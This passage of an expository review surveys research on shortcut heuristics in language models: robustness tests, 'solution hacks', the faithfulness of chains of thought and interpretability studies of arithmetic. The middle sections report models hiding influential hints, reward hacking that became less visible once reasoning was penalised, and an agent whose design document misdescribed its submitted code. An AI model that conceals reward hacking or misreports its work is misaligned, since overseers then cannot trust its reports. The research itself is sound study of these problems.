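Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found much larger swings with a simpler problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the two numbers, which never exceeded 7, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4's accuracy was close to 0% on one version and close to 100% on another, a difference that a constant rate of slips could not have produced.

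To check whether the numbers or the family relations caused the difficulty, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question. The models did well on all the versions when asked how many siblings Alice had or how many girls there were in total. The total number of girls is also M + 1, so the models could do the sum and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably do so when asked about her brother's sisters.

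Most of these models date from 2024, but reasoning models from early 2025 also had trouble with a variant about friends. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder mathematics, and 59% on the friends problem. A smaller model trained on R1's output scored 94% and 0.3% on the same two tests. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent, though the researchers could not rule out that similar problems had been in their training data.

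These results show that the models lacked a reliable method for the problem, but not what the models did instead, because Nezhurina and colleagues had no hypothesis about the models' strategy that predicted which numbers would cause failure. They also acknowledge that their variations come from a narrow family of puzzles.

### When errors cancel out

Averages can also hide a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of made-up words, formed from random letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. Total accuracy hardly changed for most of the eight models they tested, and for GPT-5.5 it never changed by more than 0.9 points.

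The researchers then looked at one question at a time. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it. For question i, the change is

Δᵢ = accuracy with the extra text − accuracy without it

and they define instability as the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores whether the change was for better or worse. If the extra text raises one question from 50% to 100% and lowers another from 100% to 50%, the average change is zero but the instability is 50 points.

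On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of mostly academic multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's total accuracy did not change. Its instability was 4.3 points, and its accuracy fell by an average of 20 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3's total accuracy fell by 3 points, and its accuracy on the worst tenth fell by 53. These figures allow for random variation between repeated runs.

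A random string of letters can't be a clue to the answer, so these flips are not evidence of a shortcut in the benchmark. The changes on MMLU-Pro were uncorrelated between models, whereas a shared shortcut should have made the extra text disturb many of the same questions in each model. Of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro, 62% were calculation mistakes, which suggests unreliable execution more than a wrong rule. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason in writing before answering reduced its instability from 4.3 points to 1.3.

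The study still shows that an edit can change many individual answers without changing the total score, so Zhang and colleagues are right to want results for each question. One changed answer is also weak evidence, because if ten meaningless words can flip it, a meaningful edit may have flipped it for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Comparing the edit with an irrelevant one of the same length helps to separate the effect of the meaning from the effect of adding text. Li and colleagues did this in CORE-100 by adding either a clause that stated the constraint or an equally long remark about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the couch. The irrelevant remarks had almost no effect on average, while the relevant clauses helped the models that had been missing constraints.

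### Borrowing controls from psychology

Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study babies and animals, who can't be asked how they solved a problem either. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, Mitchell proposes that researchers consider rival explanations for every success and run control experiments to test each one. She also recommends varying the test items, looking for the mechanism behind a result, studying errors and publishing negative findings.

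The main limit of such tests is that somebody has to think of the rival explanation, as another of Mitchell's examples shows. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill over one that pushed it down. Their controls included a check that infants did not simply prefer upward movement. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

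Nobody tested the bounce for five years. A language model can use cues that people would never notice, so a model that passes every available control might still rely on a cue nobody has considered. Mitchell complains that follow-up work on old results is rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss it as incremental.

Failing a control doesn't always prove that a model uses a heuristic, because the edit may have made the task harder. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles (if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?) and then on the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, and the models did much worse. The shuffled alphabet therefore didn't make the puzzles harder for everyone, but it could be hard for a language model for reasons unrelated to analogy.

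Developmental psychologists deal with this by distinguishing competence from performance. Young infants don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, which Jean Piaget took as evidence that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that the infants might know this but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements. Similarly, when Mitchell's group gave models visual puzzles as images, some models described the intended rule correctly but failed because they misjudged the size of the grid. The extra questions about Alice's family helped draw the same distinction by showing that the models could handle the separate steps.

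Even a well-designed test loses value once it is public. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem, and its accuracy rose from about 0 to nearly 100% on most versions. It also did well when they replaced Alice with Bob, but it failed on a closely related problem that included both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the original problem appeared online, showed the same pattern, so the researchers suspect that it was trained on the problem too.

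Pairs of questions offer some protection against memorized answers. A model that had memorized "drive" from the viral car-wash question would get the gift-card version wrong. But once both versions are online, a model can memorize both. Changing the numbers or names would not have caught the retrained Llama model, so testers also need new problems that require the same reasoning.

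## Does a model's written reasoning show the shortcut it took?

A tester has to suspect a heuristic before writing a conflict item for it, but reading how a model reached its answer could reveal one that nobody had suspected. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, also leave a log of their actions. Either record might show that a correct answer was a lucky guess.

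### Right answers without a derivation

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in written solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They call a solution a "solution hack" if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability the problem is meant to test with a method that experts wouldn't accept as a way of using that ability. Experts may accept many methods for a problem, so a solution isn't a hack just because it differs from the official one.

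Three questions put the definition into practice:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was designed to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- Does it bypass the ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. In two of the chemistry solutions, a model identified a metal salt by testing candidates. In the first, the model derived an equation from the measurements, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In the second, the salt was 81% thallium by mass. The model started from thallium sulphate, found that it fitted, and stopped. It never calculated that thallium carbonate would be 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%.

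In the main mathematical example, the model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. Consecutive primes of this size are close together, so all six must be near the sixth root of N, about 200,162. The model tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six primes until one product equalled N. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number-theoretic derivation they expected.

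Twenty-one experts labeled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts judged 35.2% to be hacks, with the highest rate in mathematics (45.9%) and the lowest in physics (26.5%). The researchers included extra solutions that an automatic judge had flagged, so these figures do not estimate the ordinary rate.

To label thousands more solutions, the researchers used a panel of the same three models, none of which judged its own work. The panel agreed with 75% of the experts' labels. It caught 61% of the hacks they had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean.

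The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Part of this rise occurred because weaker models attempted only the harder problems. For the strongest current version of each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Difficulty was not the only influence, since hacks were rarest on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. This may be because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess than whole numbers.

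These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. To find out how much hacks add to a model's score, Ren and colleagues calculated derivation-adjusted accuracy, which gives credit only for answers that are both correct and not hacked:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems right, and the panel judged 21.0% of those right answers to be hacks. Excluding the hacks gives an adjusted accuracy of 38.0% (48.1% × 0.79).

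| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers judged to be hacks | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Across the eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of credited answers were hacks by this measure. The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Gemini was harder to flag because it was on the judging panel and could not judge itself. Both of the other judges had to agree to flag a Gemini answer, while two votes out of three were enough to flag one from GPT-5.5.

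Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, since the panel missed 40 of the experts' hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. That reasoning works only where hacks are common. If a share p of solutions are hacks, a panel with these error rates will flag

0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

which is less than p only if p is above about 30%. For a model that rarely takes shortcuts, the panel could exaggerate the problem. On the other side, the researchers made a separate correction for how they had chosen the 300 solutions, using an earlier automatic judge, and it raised the estimated rate in all three subjects. In chemistry it went from about 21% to 38%.

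### Forbidding the shortcuts

If a model could have properly derived the answers it reached by shortcuts, an instruction against shortcuts should make it derive them. Ren and colleagues tried four such instructions on the three panel models. The strictest told the model to name its method before starting and to mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

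| | Standard instruction | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged to be hacks | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Derivation-adjusted accuracy | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Model declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

Accuracy fell by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4, so hacked answers account for a little over half of the loss. The rest came from sound solutions that the models no longer produced because of the instruction. A milder version, which permitted exhaustive search where that was the intended method, left adjusted accuracy at 35.1%.

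Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the hacked answers were beyond the models' real reasoning ability. The results on the hardest problems fit that conclusion. On competition mathematics, however, telling the models to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could derive some of the answers that they hacked by default. A hacked answer is therefore weak evidence that a model could not have reached it by reasoning.

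### Is a numerical search a shortcut?

Searching near the sixth root is a sensible way to solve the prime problem, and it also proves the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Once six primes multiply to N, no other six can. Ren and colleagues object that the model only checked a candidate against the given product, but that check is conclusive here, and their own list of legitimate methods includes testing candidates in such cases. The label then depends entirely on the claim that the problem was meant to test some other derivation, which they don't spell out.

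They accept that the label depends on a test's purpose. An early version of their judge flagged 75.5% of answers to recall questions, where remembering the answer is the intended method, and they advise against using the measure on such questions. The final instructions to the judges also allow enumeration where it is part of the intended method. But the judges receive only the problem and the solution, so they have to infer what the problem was meant to test, and their instructions are to expect a principled derivation. Also, only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often experts would agree about a problem's purpose.

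The prime-number example also fails to separate two faults, using an unintended method and using an unreliable one. The search would work equally well on another product of six consecutive primes of that size, but the thallium method could easily fail if two salts contained nearly the same share of metal. In a physics example, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. It got stuck, wrote "I've seen this", and correctly answered that the shape was a parabola. The same answer would be wrong for a rope with a nonzero natural length.

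Derivation-adjusted accuracy deducts the same amount for the prime search as for the remembered parabola. It is a reasonable measure of how often models derive their answers on a test of derivation. Predicting where a model will fail requires examining each shortcut and working out which changes to the problem would break it. A computer check can at least settle whether a mathematical proof is complete.

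### Do models mention what influenced them?

All of this assumes that the written solution accurately records how the model got its answer. Ren and colleagues found one solution in which the model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The automatic judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the assumption more directly in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion of which answer was right, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Because they had planted the hint, they knew it had influenced the model and could check whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends these experiments.

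Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. The share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rates are hard to measure precisely, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

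A model's chain of thought can reveal a shortcut that its final answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, neither the chain of thought nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. Companies often withhold the full reasoning of their most advanced models, so outside researchers may have only the final answers to read.

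Unlike a planted hint, a shortcut in a benchmark usually points to the right answer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, their written reasoning may reveal least about the shortcuts that raise their scores. A hint is also easy to put into words, whereas a model that relied on the frequency of certain words in a question might have no way to report doing so.

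Researchers can also test written reasoning by altering it. Young describes earlier work in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a step is changed, it probably didn't depend on that step. The results varied a great deal between tasks, so a chain of thought that reflects a model's method on one benchmark may not do so on another.

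Given these findings, written reasoning is better evidence that a model remembered an answer than that it didn't. If the model writes "I've seen this" and then gives a parabola, there is good reason to suspect that it remembered the answer, but a clean derivation is a weaker reason to rule that out.

### When training penalises the reasoning

A developer who finds shortcuts in a model's reasoning might want to penalise them there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. These shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

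Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop is in the count of terms, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell by much less. If the model took 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most hacks still left a trace in the reasoning, but someone counting the terms would have thought hacking was declining steeply when it was increasing.

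In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but one small run is not enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone looking for shortcuts in a chain of thought therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model or have evidence from its internal computations.

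### What agents do and what they write

A log of actions is harder for a model to get wrong than its written reasoning, because the software around the model records the log. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs in a benchmark where agents design parts of computers, such as the rule a processor's cache follows to discard old data. A simulator compares each design's performance with a baseline, and the platform records the agent's commands, edits and results.

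In one setting, the agents had to submit a design without trying it in the simulator. On two of the six tasks that required program code, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the starter file unchanged. In another run, Gemma 4 31B had to design a branch predictor, which guesses the path a program will take next. Its design document described a predictor with a single table, but the code it submitted combined two predictors and a component that chose between them.

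Neither would have been apparent from the performance figure. Comparing files was enough to catch the first. The second may have been an honest failure to update the document after a change of plan, but anyone who relied on the document would have credited the result to the wrong mechanism.

Five other tasks differed only in how the processors had to exchange data. GPT-5.5 chose among three communication methods depending on the task, while the other three agents submitted a ring all five times. One of those three, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the requested workload analysis in 94% of the tasks that asked for one, but on these five the analysis evidently didn't affect its design. Wang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task and setting, so these cases show that such mismatches occur but can't show how often they do.

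### Telling apart models with the same score

A transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and actions, can be informative even if it shows no particular shortcut. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to 100%, so the score can't distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether these models could still be told apart by their correct solutions.

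The researchers recreated saturation using older results. They took the questions that the three strongest models of one half-year all answered correctly, and collected correct solutions to them from models released in the next half-year. From these solutions alone, they tried to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions. They compared four methods with a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

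| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Simple features, such as length and style | 0.86 |
| Numerical summary of the text | 1.01 |
| A language model scores each transcript | 1.01 |
| A language model compares pairs of transcripts | 0.26 |

Only comparing pairs clearly beat the baseline across the 16 new models. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress, and new models are usually stronger than old ones. Even so, the judge must have found something in the correct solutions that distinguished the models. In individual subjects, the advantage was statistically clear only for coding and cybersecurity.

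Removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts made predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. Removing the record of tool use had a similar effect in cybersecurity but none in coding. Removing the messages that models wrote alongside their work made no significant difference in any subject. In coding, the method also beat the baseline on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the judge could not see their reasoning.

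The method failed in mathematics on the first reasoning models of early 2025. Its average squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period, because it greatly underestimated what the reasoning models could do. Hiding their long reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37. The researchers had calibrated the method on models from late 2024. The judge was using a solution's appearance as a heuristic for the ability of the model that wrote it, and the heuristic failed under the distribution shift to reasoning models because the relationship between appearance and ability had changed.

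## Do a model's internal mechanisms show which heuristics it uses?

A model can rely on a cue that never appears in its explanations, so researchers also study the computations behind its answers, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Its advantage over studying people is that anyone with a copy of a model can record every number inside it, change one, and run the same question again.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a large set of neurons then transforms each list separately. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the list and adds its own fixed pattern to the list in proportion to its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

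Researchers can look for the parts that matter by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information (such as the answer to a sum) from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. To find out whether it is, researchers have to change the activations. In ablation, they set an activation to zero or to its average value and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they replace it with the activation from a different question and check whether the answer moves towards that question's answer.

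### How Llama 3 subtracts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used all of these methods to study arithmetic in four language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. They asked bare questions such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats every number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so it had to answer in one step, without written working.

For the patching, they ran a second question, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the activations. They then ran "226 − 68 =" again with the output of one part replaced by its saved value. If that part matters, the answer 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. With P for a probability before the change and P* for the same probability after it, they measured

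effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Suppose patching one part lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The effect is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. A part that plays no role has an effect of zero.

Only a few attention heads had a large effect. They copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough for any one operation.

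The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number left a certain remainder after division or had certain digits in certain places, or when the two numbers were equal. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

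None of these neurons could do a subtraction alone, but their effects add up. In this simplified version of 226 − 68, only the first neuron comes from the study, and each one adds a point to the answers it favours:

| The neuron favours | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers from 130 to 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answers ending in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
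| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, gets the highest total, although each neuron also adds to the totals of many other numbers. The first neuron can respond without the exact answer, because the rough sizes of 226 and 68 are enough to place the difference between 150 and 180.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor a memorized table of answers. To test this, they disabled all the neurons that matched one heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on questions where that heuristic applied, and by less on other questions. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same question lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

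Llama's wrong answers are harder to explain. On average, more neurons applied to the questions it got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had first suspected that too few heuristics applied to the failed questions. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the failed questions, but the difference is too small to help much in predicting which questions the model will fail.

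They also followed another model, Pythia 6.9B, through its training. The heuristics already accounted for its arithmetic at the earliest stage where it did well, and they gradually came to resemble the final set. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas the network trained on coloured digits had moved from one feature to another.

The neuron labels are approximate. People chose the patterns by looking at plots, and a neuron counted as matching a pattern if the pattern covered at least 60% of the questions that activated the neuron most. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can impose human categories on a model this way. They add that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently, because the methods taught in school depend on handling digits separately.

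### How Claude adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar combination of rough size and exact digits when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95.

This works because the last digit leaves only every tenth number as a candidate, so the answer is still right if the estimate is off by almost 5. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A model that adds this way should therefore sometimes be wrong by exactly 10. But a pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so we could not tell from the mistake alone which method produced it, though the internal evidence can distinguish the two.

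Claude's own explanation didn't match the method the researchers had traced inside the model. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the standard explanation in text written by people.

### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, looked for heuristics in a task where two obvious cues can conflict. The number 110 is larger than 1.2, but a metre is longer than a centimetre. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on lengths and weights, and measured how close each comparison was by

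margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the number part is 1.96 and the unit part is −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Accuracy was high for large margins and fell sharply near zero. That alone says little about the method, since a model that converted the units correctly but imprecisely would also fail on close comparisons. The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer, using different sets of cues. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the cues explained these shares of the variation in its preferences:

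| Cues used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The coarsest cues predicted the model's preferences best, especially on close comparisons. "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m" contain the same two cues but have different right answers, so a model that relied only on those cues would choose the same side both times and get one wrong.

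Sasaki and colleagues then searched the activations for one set of directions that carried the difference between the numbers and another that carried the difference between the units. They replaced the activations along the first set with those from a second question, and the activations along the other set with those from a third. If the new number difference is 2 and the new unit difference is −1, for example, the total is positive and the model should choose the first quantity. The models' choices matched such predictions more often than they matched predictions based on converting both quantities to a common unit.

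The interventions suggest that the models handle numbers and units separately, but a method that does this is not necessarily a heuristic. The number difference and the unit difference add up to the exact margin, so a model that represented both precisely and added them would always be right. The evidence that the method is a heuristic comes from the table, where coarse versions of the two differences predict the preferences much better than exact ones.

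The researchers warn that their analyses do not uniquely identify the mechanism or completely rule out other explanations. Looking inside a model gets around part of Anderson's argument about mimicry, because two procedures that give identical answers can respond differently when someone changes an intermediate step. But interventions still let researchers compare only the explanations someone has proposed.

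### The same sum in digits, words and code

A model may solve a problem in one form and fail on the same problem in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated whether this happens because the model uses different neurons for each form. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare digits, as word problems and as Python code, which the models read but could not run. Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplications right as bare digits, 65% as word problems and 97% as code.

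The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three forms, then kept those common to all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Disabling the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues next took calculations that a model got right in another form but wrong in digits, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% for multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the forms share a single circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model fails.

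The experiment does not show where the error began. These neurons raise the scores of particular answers, so copying their activations may just transfer the right answer. The error could have started in an earlier layer that processed the question incorrectly and passed on the wrong information. Also, on average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched the same types of heuristic in all three forms, although partial matches were common.

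### Can internal evidence predict failure?

All these studies explain behaviour on questions researchers had already asked. Internal evidence would be more useful if it could predict failures on new inputs, which a benchmark score often can't do.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checked whether the intermediate values that a correct solution needs were present and affecting the output. When the inputs changed, predictions based on features with a causal role held up better than predictions based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. But someone must first work out the mechanism for the task, which is still hard for anything complicated.

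*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) suggests that a causal role isn't always necessary. It examined hundreds of small networks that were trained on an artificial classification task and then applied different rules to new kinds of input. For example, if every training string of brackets is either properly nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, a network can learn to check the nesting or just to compare the two counts. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but aren't properly nested.

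In the study, networks whose attention followed the nested structure of familiar inputs usually applied a nested rule to new inputs, even where ablation showed that the rule did not depend on those attention patterns. The patterns therefore helped predict which rule these networks would apply, but they might not do so in networks trained differently, since the rule can work without them.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of such predictions so far, a competition on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. The changes include new wording, new names, typos, irrelevant information, and a premise added or removed so that the problem has no solution. In the organisers' examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem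 fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on another fell from 100% to 10% when the problem no longer had a solution.

The organisers tried two simple ways to predict robustness in one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe that read the model's activations at the end of the question was 58.4% accurate, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was 69.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

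The lower figure is probably too high. It comes from the best-performing layer, as Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, their report on entering the competition. Even if every layer's predictions were random, the best one would likely score above 50%. The probe's accuracy was 50.1% averaged over all layers, and 55.2% when the layer was chosen without using the test cases. The confidence classifier did better, but low confidence can be a sign of a mistake without showing which heuristic caused it.

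Ishraq and colleagues found 20 cases in the organisers' labelled data where two of the four small models had a label for the same problem, and the labels agreed in all 20. Robustness seemed to depend more on the problem than on how a particular model solved it. They therefore trained probes to estimate, from a model's activations, how long another model would need to reason about the problem, and predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust.

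The probe predicted 28 of 34 labelled cases correctly, compared with 24 for a rule based on problem length and 18 for always making the same prediction for a given model. This was not an independent test, because the researchers had used the same cases to decide that easier meant more robust. On the competition's hidden validation cases, the probe got 10 of 14 right for small models and 14 of 21 on the main track, compared with 9 and 12 for the constant predictions.

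The relationship reversed on a different set of problems, so the probe's own predictions also failed under distribution shift. The probe ranked a randomly chosen robust case above a randomly chosen fragile one 88% of the time on the olympiad problems, but only 35% of the time on problems from MATH, an easier collection. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers suspect the reversal occurred because one kind of rewrite, which caused most of the failures on MATH, had been applied more often to its easy problems.

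A probe can find information in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Ishraq and colleagues pushed one model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with difficulty. The probe's readings in later layers changed, but the model reasoned for just as long as before. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a stronger push might have had an effect.

The labels in the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* don't quite measure whether a model truly understands a problem or is "faking it", which is the distinction promised on the challenge's website. According to Ishraq and colleagues, the change that most often decided a label was a new premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, though this estimate rests on only seven problems. In a related test, one of the models noticed the contradiction in none of 274 attempts. Failing to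 check the premises is a real weakness, but a model that does so could still have solved the original problem by a sound derivation.

The organisers planned a workshop for 11 December 2026 and had apparently not published final results by the start of that month. The figures above, from a few dozen cases, are therefore only an early indication of how well such methods work.

### Is a bag of heuristics real arithmetic?

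*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) argues against assuming that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one, however well the model performs. The paper calls this assumption mechanistic chauvinism. Concluding from Llama's neurons that the model doesn't really do arithmetic would be this kind of inference. Addition is one of the paper's examples. A model could learn a general method of adding that no person uses, and it would still be competent at addition.

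The mathematics supports them to some extent. Any whole number can be identified from its last digit and a range of ten consecutive numbers that contains it. A network with reliable neurons for every last digit and every such range could therefore get every answer right, up to some limit. The network's overall method would not be a heuristic, even though each neuron would be one because it responds to only part of the relevant information.

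Llama's actual collection of heuristics is not that good. For numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token, Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. That error rate is a reason to doubt its multiplication, whether or not it multiplies the way people do. The school method also works on numbers of any length, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied only single-token answers, so their results don't show whether the same neurons would help add twenty-digit numbers.

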